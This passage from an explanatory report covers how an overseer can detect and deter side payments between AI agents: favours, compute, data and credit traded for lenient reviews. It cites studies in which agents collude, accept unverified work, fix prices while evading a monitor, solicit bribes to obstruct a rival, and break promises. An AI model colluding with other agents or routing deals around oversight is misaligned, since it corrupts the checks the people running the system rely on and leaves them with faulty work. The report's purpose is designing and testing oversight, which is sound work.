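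### Signs of an exchange

The overseer usually has to infer favours from the way agents treat each other. Each of the following signs also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Lopsided approvals:** the reviewer approves the writer's reports more often than anyone else's | The writer's reports are better | Whether the approved reports contain more errors than other agents' approved reports |
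| **Unexplained help:** an agent works on a task that nobody assigned to it | The agent is responding to a reasonable request, or expects the result to help its own task | Whether it also helps agents that can't do anything for it |
| **Stable pairs:** two agents keep choosing each other when others are free | They have complementary skills, or save time because they know each other's work | Whether they work faster or better together than with other partners |

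Suppose the reviewer approves 38 of the writer's last 40 reports without changes, but only 32 of the researcher's last 40. The overseer has a person recheck 20 approved reports from each. If the person finds errors in one report from each, the writer's reports are probably just better. If they find errors in six of the writer's reports and one of the researcher's, the reviewer has been lenient with the writer.

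*Sticky Collusion* shows that leniency still isn't proof of a favour. The reviewer may have learned that the writer's summaries are usually reliable. To find out whether the reviewer expects something in return, the overseer can remove the writer's name from the reports for a few weeks. A reviewer doing the writer a favour has to know which reports are the writer's, so its leniency should disappear unless it recognises the writer's style. But a reviewer that trusts any well-written summary will remain lenient.

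The overseer can also stop the writer from helping the reviewer and see whether the approvals change. The test may have to run for a while, because in an arrangement with chips the reviewer might owe the writer three favours when the help stops, and would go on repaying them. If the approvals do change, the overseer should check that the reviewer isn't just doing worse work without the help.

Unexplained help is hard to measure because there is often no record of who received it. The earlier checks on task labels and job outputs can reveal proxy use, but they miss advice sent in a message, and a page of good advice may be worth as much as an hour of GPU time. Timing can provide a clue. If the writer helps the reviewer mostly in the days before a report is due, the overseer has a reason to look at those reports first, though the two may simply talk more when they are working on the same report.

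An overseer who watches every pair will also see patterns that arise by chance. If all six agents checked each other's work, there would be 30 checker-author pairs. If each honest pair had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold for suspicion, one or two would cross it on average even if no agent did any favours. These signs are therefore better for choosing which approvals to recheck than for deciding which agents to penalise.

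### What rotation and memory limits cost

Rotation and memory limits weaken honest cooperation for the same reason they weaken corrupt favours. Gioffré (2024) explains that partners can cooperate easily because each can see how the other has behaved and respond to it, which people can't do if they change partners and know nothing of each other's past. Bernard, Fanning and Yuksel (2017) describe an experiment by Brown, Falk and Fehr in which people cooperated more when they could identify their partners from earlier rounds.

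The figures above give a rough idea of the cost. A pair of agents that help each other gains $6 per favour and averages 0.4 favours per round, for a gain of $2.40 per round. If the six agents form 15 such pairs and work for 20 rounds a month, rotating all of them could cost the firm $720 a month in lost help. Separating only the writer and the reviewer would cost $48. The firm can recover some of this by assigning the help as a task, so that it no longer depends on a favour in return.

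The real loss may be smaller, because agents don't always need a lasting relationship to cooperate. Camera and Casari's *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future* found that cooperation could survive among anonymous strangers in laboratory games with people. This also means that rotation won't reliably end corrupt favours.

Rotation can also spread a bad convention. In *Sticky Collusion*, when rewards continued and a fresh agent from a different model replaced one of the two, the pair returned to accepting unverified work within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Two fresh agents began accepting it within five episodes in 38 of 90 runs. If the firm moves a lenient reviewer from the writer to the researcher without fixing the cause, the reviewer and the writer may each carry the habit into a new pair.

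Memory limits worked better in that study, but only if they removed nearly everything. Deleting one type of material, whether messages, private notes or the reasons for past verdicts, ended the behaviour in only one of nine combinations of model and material. In a small test with GPT-6-Luna after rewards had ended, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped the behaviour at once, while those that remembered five continued for a few episodes before stopping. But an agent with such a short memory would also forget what it had learned about a client, and might repeat a mistake that a colleague corrected a month earlier.

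The firm can limit this drawback by wiping only the reviewer's memory before each report. The other five agents keep their experience, while the reviewer has to reread the client's instructions each time. In *Sticky Collusion*, fresh agents that replaced a partner of the same model always began by rejecting unverified work, even when rewards were on offer. A reviewer that starts afresh for every report never gets past this stage. The writer could still remind the reviewer of an old favour, but the reviewer would have no memory of it. Fresh GPT-6-Luna agents refused all 27 appeals of this kind.

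## Choosing what to restrict and checking whether trade moves elsewhere

Blocking agents from trading one resource achieves little if they can easily switch to another. Before restricting anything, an overseer should compare the resources and work out which ones agents could trade for something like a lenient review.

### The resources compared

The table assumes that the firm holds its agents' wallets, gives each agent its own keys and sends all their calls to models and tools through a gateway.

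| Resource | Is it fungible? | Is a transfer observable? | Can the overseer meter it? | Can the overseer restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | Yes | Yes, but not its purpose | Yes | Yes, with caps and lists of recipients |
| API credit | Partly: most agents can use model calls | Spending is, proxy use isn't | Yes | Budgets, yes; proxy use, only partly |
| Compute time | Partly: the GPU and the timing have to suit the job | The job is, its beneficiary isn't | Yes | Yes, with quotas and by reclaiming idle time |
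| Tool access | No | Yes with exchanged tokens, no with copied keys | Yes with exchanged tokens | Yes, with narrow scopes and short expiry times |
| Data | No | Reading is, passing it on usually isn't | Reads, but not their value | Only before an agent reads it |
| Favours | No | Rarely | No | Only indirectly, through rotation and memory limits |

Without those systems, the overseer could meter and restrict far less.

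### A worked choice for the six agents

Suppose the writer again wants to buy an approval worth $20 to it. Giving the approval costs the reviewer $5, and each side faces a $10 penalty. The values below for k (transfer efficiency) and q (the chance of detection) are illustrative guesses.

The table uses a rearranged form of the deal condition. The reviewer needs $5 plus its expected penalty of $10 × q, so the writer must pay at least that amount divided by k. The deal goes through if this minimum payment plus the writer's expected penalty is at most $20.

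| Resource | k | q | Value the reviewer needs | Least the writer can pay | Writer's total cost | Does the deal go through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | 0.99 | 0.9 | $14.00 | $14.14 | $23.14 | No |
| API credit, by proxy use | 0.8 | 0.5 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $17.50 | Yes |
| Idle compute | 3 | 0.6 | $11.00 | $3.67 | $9.67 | Yes |
| Tool access | 0.3 | 0.8 | $13.00 | $43.33 | $51.33 | No |
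| Data | 5 | 0.3 | $8.00 | $1.60 | $4.60 | Yes |
| Favours | 2 | 0.1 | $6.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | Yes |

Stablecoins lose almost no value in the transfer, so that deal fails only because the overseer is likely to notice it. If q fell below 0.74, the deal would go through. An overseer who has a complete ledger but seldom checks it therefore can't rely on this result.

Tool access fails mainly because the reviewer has little use for most tools. Even in the repository example, where k was 80, access was worth only $8 to the reviewer, less than the $13 it needs here.

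The other four deals go through if the reviewer can use enough of what the writer offers. The next table shows how much each value would have to change to stop the deal if the others stayed the same.

| Resource | k below | q above | Penalty above | Value the reviewer can use below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API credit | 0.67 | 0.61 | $12.22 | $10 |
| Idle compute | 0.79 | Even 1 isn't enough | $22.92 | $11 |
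| Data | 0.47 | Even 1 isn't enough | $52.78 | $8 |
| Favours | 0.32 | Even 1 isn't enough | $116.67 | $6 |

API credit needs the smallest change. The overseer could read a somewhat larger sample of calls, or raise the penalty from $10 to $13.

A $10 penalty isn't enough to deter trades in compute, data and favours even if detection is certain, so limiting how much the reviewer can gain is often easier. If every agent can use idle GPUs for free, the writer's help with compute in the earlier example is worth at most $8 a month to the reviewer, less than the $11 it needs. Opening harmless datasets to all six agents does the same for data, and a shared helper agent makes favours less valuable.

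The penalty for favours has to be so high because the overseer detects only one in ten. If it detected half, a penalty of $24 would be enough.

### Why a single block may not be enough

With these numbers, the writer would pay with a favour, at a total cost of $4.00. If the overseer somehow stopped favours, the writer could pay in data for only 60 cents more. If data were also blocked, it could use idle compute for $9.67, and if that were blocked too, API credit for $17.50. The overseer would have to stop all four before the approval became too expensive. Blocking API credit alone would change nothing, because the writer has cheaper ways to pay.

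The overseer can avoid this problem by acting on the approval instead of the payment. Suppose that a person rechecks a fraction q of the approved reports before they go out, always recognises a bought approval, cancels it and imposes the penalty. The writer then expects to gain:

(1 − q) × $20 − q × $10 = $20 − $30q

This falls to zero when q is two-thirds, so the writer then has no reason to pay for an approval, in any resource and at any value of k. If the writer produces 20 reports a week, someone would have to recheck about 13 of them, which would remove much of the benefit of having a reviewer. Raising the penalty to $30 would reduce the number to eight.

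### Evidence on whether agents switch

The calculation assumes that agents know all their options and pick the cheapest. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built simulated worlds to see whether AI agents would start to trade without being told to.

The 24 main worlds each had six identical agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day and 0.08 for each call to its model, and it dropped out when it had none left. Agents could earn more energy only by solving cybersecurity tasks. There were three tasks a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and software checked the solutions. The agents could also send messages, vote, stand for office and give each other energy.

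Zhang and Shang first ran a separate world without any tasks. The agents sent 83 messages and elected leaders who chose supplies for the group, but nobody transferred any energy, even though all six still had some when they reached a separate limit on model calls. In the 12 worlds with tasks in the main comparison, agents made 86 transfers averaging 1.6 units. Two of those worlds had no transfers, so productive work made trade possible but didn't guarantee it. The evidence that trade needs productive work is weak because it comes from a single world without tasks.

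In half of those 12 worlds, the agents elected a leader who decided which agents got the tasks. In the other half, they held the same elections, but the system assigned the tasks at random. Agents promised task access ten times when the leader controlled the tasks and never when assignment was random. An overseer can therefore remove task access as a possible currency by not letting agents allocate work to each other.

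Another four worlds come closest to testing whether trade moves elsewhere. The agents could still see and transfer energy, but running out no longer had any effect. These worlds had 1 energy transfer, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where energy mattered. They also had more promises of task access (36, compared with 9) and more exchanges of votes for tasks (5, compared with 2).

This looks like displacement, but there are good reasons for doubt:

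- **Different agents changed.** GPT agents accounted for 39 of the 40 lost transfers but made no more promises than before. All 27 extra promises came from DeepSeek agents, which had hardly transferred energy in the first place.
- **The agents had more time.** All the agents lasted the full 25 days when energy had no effect, whereas agents in the 12 worlds of the main comparison lasted 11 days on average. If the matched worlds were typical, promises rose from about 3.4 to 6 per 100 days of agent activity, which is less than double.
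- **Energy became worthless.** An agent that couldn't run out of energy no longer needed any from others. If the system had blocked transfers instead, agents close to running out would still have needed help and might have looked harder for another way to pay for it.

Agents can bargain with task access when energy has no value, but the results, from only four worlds in each group, don't show that any agent replaced one form of payment with the other. Promises were a poor substitute, because only 9 of the 36 led to the promised task. In one of the 24 worlds, a candidate promised another agent a task in return for its support, won the election, gave the tasks to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

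Rewording the instructions had much less effect. Removing the instruction to survive, or replacing political terms with neutral ones, changed the number of transfers by less than two per world.

Restrictions on messages provide a partial parallel. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five sellers and five buyers trade for 30 rounds. In some sessions, a monitoring agent read the sellers' messages, and if it found clear collusion, all the sellers lost most of their ability to communicate. They kept trying to coordinate through the limited communication they still had, but less successfully. The average price fell from $90.52 to $86.24, below the competitive level of $90.

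This effect disappeared when the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down sellers with low margins. The average price was then about $96 with or without monitoring. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, and they knew about the monitoring from the start, so it is unclear how much of the original fall was due to the limit on messages. Still, an overseer who restricts a resource should also check whether the agents' targets push them to make deals.

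Prisons provide a much clearer case of displacement. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes how prisoners of war used cigarettes as money, and how trade slowed and often went back to barter when cigarettes ran short. Prisoners in US federal prisons later used cigarettes as money too, until the prisons banned smoking in 2004. Scheck (2008) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that they then used tinned and packaged mackerel instead, which cost about a dollar, kept well and didn't appeal to many people as food. But prisoners deal with many people over several years and have a lot to gain from finding a new currency, whereas a writer and a reviewer who want one approval need only something the reviewer can use.

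### Separating the agents' economy from the outside one

An operator can let agents trade with each other and control what passes between their market and the rest of the economy, instead of blocking a resource. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call such a market a sandbox economy. The more that events inside it affect the outside economy, or vice versa, the more permeable it is. They suggest that a special currency for agents could partly insulate the outside economy, making a crash among fast-trading agents less likely to spread.

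The firm could give each of its six agents 500 tokens a month to spend on GPU time, model calls and each other's help, and refuse to exchange them for dollars. An agent at another company would have no use for the tokens. The writer could still use them to pay the reviewer, but the firm would have a record of every transfer and could reverse it. But as with EpochX credits, the tokens could make side payments easier, and agents could still do each other favours without them.

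Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The firm's purchaser, for example, has to buy data from outside suppliers. They also argue that no single organisation can decide how permeable the whole agent economy will be, so companies would have to coordinate. A firm can control its own wallets and gateway, but not what its suppliers' agents accept as payment.

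In a follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "leakage problem", where every channel that makes the agents' market useful is also a way for something harmful to get out. They recommend that operators define, monitor and control each channel, and have people check actions with real-world effects. But they warn that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people checking.

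They also propose tiny taxes on interactions between agents, mainly to discourage spam. These would do little against side payments. At a cent per message, an agent that sends 2,000 messages a day would pay $20 a day, but a writer and a reviewer who arrange a deal in six messages would pay only 6 cents. Neither *Virtual Agent Economies* nor *Distributional AGI Safety* tests its proposals.

### Deposits and rewards for reporting

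An overseer can also leave resources unrestricted and give agents a reason to report each other. Competition authorities already do this with cartels, where the first company to confess can avoid a fine. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the example of the truck manufacturer MAN, which escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. They suggest a similar scheme for AI agents, in which those that report later benefit less.

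Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested a version with deposits:

1. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins the system.
2. An agent that is part of a collusive plan can report it anonymously before it causes any damage. It has to put down a second deposit to do so.
3. The system's manager watches whether the accused agents act as the report predicted. If they do, they lose their deposits to the agent that reported them. If they don't, the reporting agent loses its second deposit.

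Liu and colleagues ran simulations with ten agents that earned 100 units per task. Groups of two to five agents could collude by keeping tasks for themselves or blocking others. Without deposits, the agents always colluded. At the models' least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, or ten tasks' pay, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. At the most random setting, only deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 brought collusion close to zero in all three models tested.

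Removing parts of the scheme made it less effective. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Without rewards for reporting, GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%. Larger penalties alone don't always reduce collusion. Without rewards, DeepSeek's rate began to rise again when the deposit exceeded 3,000, and reached 53% at 4,000.

In a test by Liu and colleagues with real machines, two robot arms competed to pick up blocks while a robot car patrolled the area. One arm offered the car a share of its profit for getting in the other arm's way, and the car asked both arms to bid for its help. The arm's offer was a side payment in the strict sense, and nobody had told the agents to make one. After the researchers introduced deposits and rewards, the agents said they wouldn't collude, and some looked for chances to report others. The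 researchers describe this as a representative case and give no success rates.

Deposits help with agents that would otherwise have nothing to lose, such as one that shuts down after a single task. But the deposit has to exceed everything the reporting agent would gain by staying silent. If the reviewer could make ten deals a month with the writer, paid in money, and gained up to $15 from each, the writer's deposit would have to be more than $150. If they traded in data at k = 5 instead, the reviewer could gain up to $95 from a single deal, if it could use that much data.

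Anonymity is also much weaker in a small group. Liu and colleagues use a type of digital signature that hides the reporting agent among ten possible signers. But if only the writer and the reviewer know about a deal, the writer knows who reported it.

The scheme also relies on anonymised payments for deposits and rewards, so that even the manager can't identify the reporting agent. A firm that allows such payments loses part of the record that makes stablecoins easy to oversee. It could instead pay the reward openly and accept that agents may be more reluctant to report.

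Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on rational agents and may work less well if agents can coordinate strongly outside the system. It may also fail with agents that collude out of habit, since penalties worked unreliably in *Sticky Collusion*. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can easily copy or slightly modify an agent to escape its record. A firm can reduce this problem by requiring a new deposit for every new version.

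### What restriction costs

Restrictions also stop exchanges that help the principal. In *AI Agent Economics*, 34 of the 86 transfers went to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of the recipients were still active after it. A ban on transfers could have removed many of these recipients from the group. An operator that bans transfers should therefore provide an emergency fund for agents in difficulty.

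Taking away the leader's power to assign tasks ended promises of task access, but tasks went unassigned on 2.7 more days per world, and the longest period that any agent went without work was 1.5 days longer on average.

Holmström and Milgrom's theory and the ClawCoin experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest that trade can help the principal. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties can make agents so cautious that they stop cooperating even in legitimate ways.

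The firm can compare these losses with the harm it expects to prevent. Suppose the writer buys 20 approvals a month with idle GPU time, and each approval costs the firm $15 in corrections, or $300 in total. Other agents make honest loans totaling 60 GPU-hours a month, and each hour is worth $2 to the borrower. Blocking all loans would cost $120 a month and save up to $300.

If half of the deals moved to another resource, the block would save only $150, which is still more than it costs. The firm would break even if 60% moved. If more than that moved, it would do better to lift the block and spend the effort on rechecking approvals.

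### A before-and-after test

To find out how much trade has moved, the overseer has to start recording before the restriction begins. Each week, the records should cover:

- **The restricted resource:** every transfer, and every attempt that the system blocked.
- **The other resources:** model calls outside an agent's own tasks, GPU jobs, exchanged tokens, unusual data reads and unassigned help, for each pair of agents.
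- **The decisions:** the share of approved reports in which a person finds errors. The person shouldn't know who wrote the report or whether it dates from before or after the restriction.
- **The amount of activity:** the number of reports and active agents, so that the overseer can compare rates instead of totals.

The overseer should record transfers between all pairs of agents, because a payment may pass through a third agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for circular transactions, in which value passes through several agents and returns to the first.

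Counting promises takes more than a search for suspicious words. Zhang and Shang's text search found 169 possible promises of task access, but these included requests and hypothetical remarks. Only 54 met their stricter definition, which required a named candidate, recipient, task and election.

A reasonable schedule for the six agents is four weeks of records before the restriction, a gap of two weeks, and four weeks of records afterwards. The gap allows for agents that keep trading out of habit or still owe each other favours. At 20 reports a week, each four-week period provides 80 reports, and about 62 are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 5%, the firm would need 140 reports, or seven weeks, per period.

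The firm also needs a comparison group, because a new model or a busy month could change the results. It could restrict the resource for some pairs of agents a few weeks before restricting it for the others. Agents' instructions and targets should stay the same throughout the test.

Suppose that transfers of the restricted resource fall sharply. What this means depends on the other records for the same pair:

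| Errors in approved reports | Use of other resources by the same pair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to the normal level | No change | The restriction worked |
| Fall to the normal level | Rises | Honest work has moved to another resource |
| Stay high | Rises more than for other pairs | Displacement |
| Stay high | No change | A payment that the overseer can't see, a habit, or transfers that never paid for approvals |

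The overseer should treat the result as displacement only if errors stay high and the same two agents use more of another resource than the comparison pairs do. *AI Agent Economics* doesn't show displacement by this standard, because the agents that made more promises weren't the ones that had stopped transferring energy. If errors stay high and nothing else changes, the overseer can test for a hidden favour by removing the writer's name from its reports, or for a habit by wiping the reviewer's memory.

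Displacement may also be partial. If the normal error rate is 5% and errors in the writer's approved reports fall from 30% to 20%, the excess over the normal rate falls from 25 percentage points to 15. The block on GPU loans only breaks even at that point, with 60% of the excess remaining. But the firm would need nearly 300 reports in each period, or about 15 weeks, to distinguish a fall of that size from chance.

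A quicker check is to lift the restriction for two weeks while a person rechecks every report. If the writer and the reviewer go back to GPU loans and their use of the other resource falls again, they were probably using that resource as a substitute for the loans.
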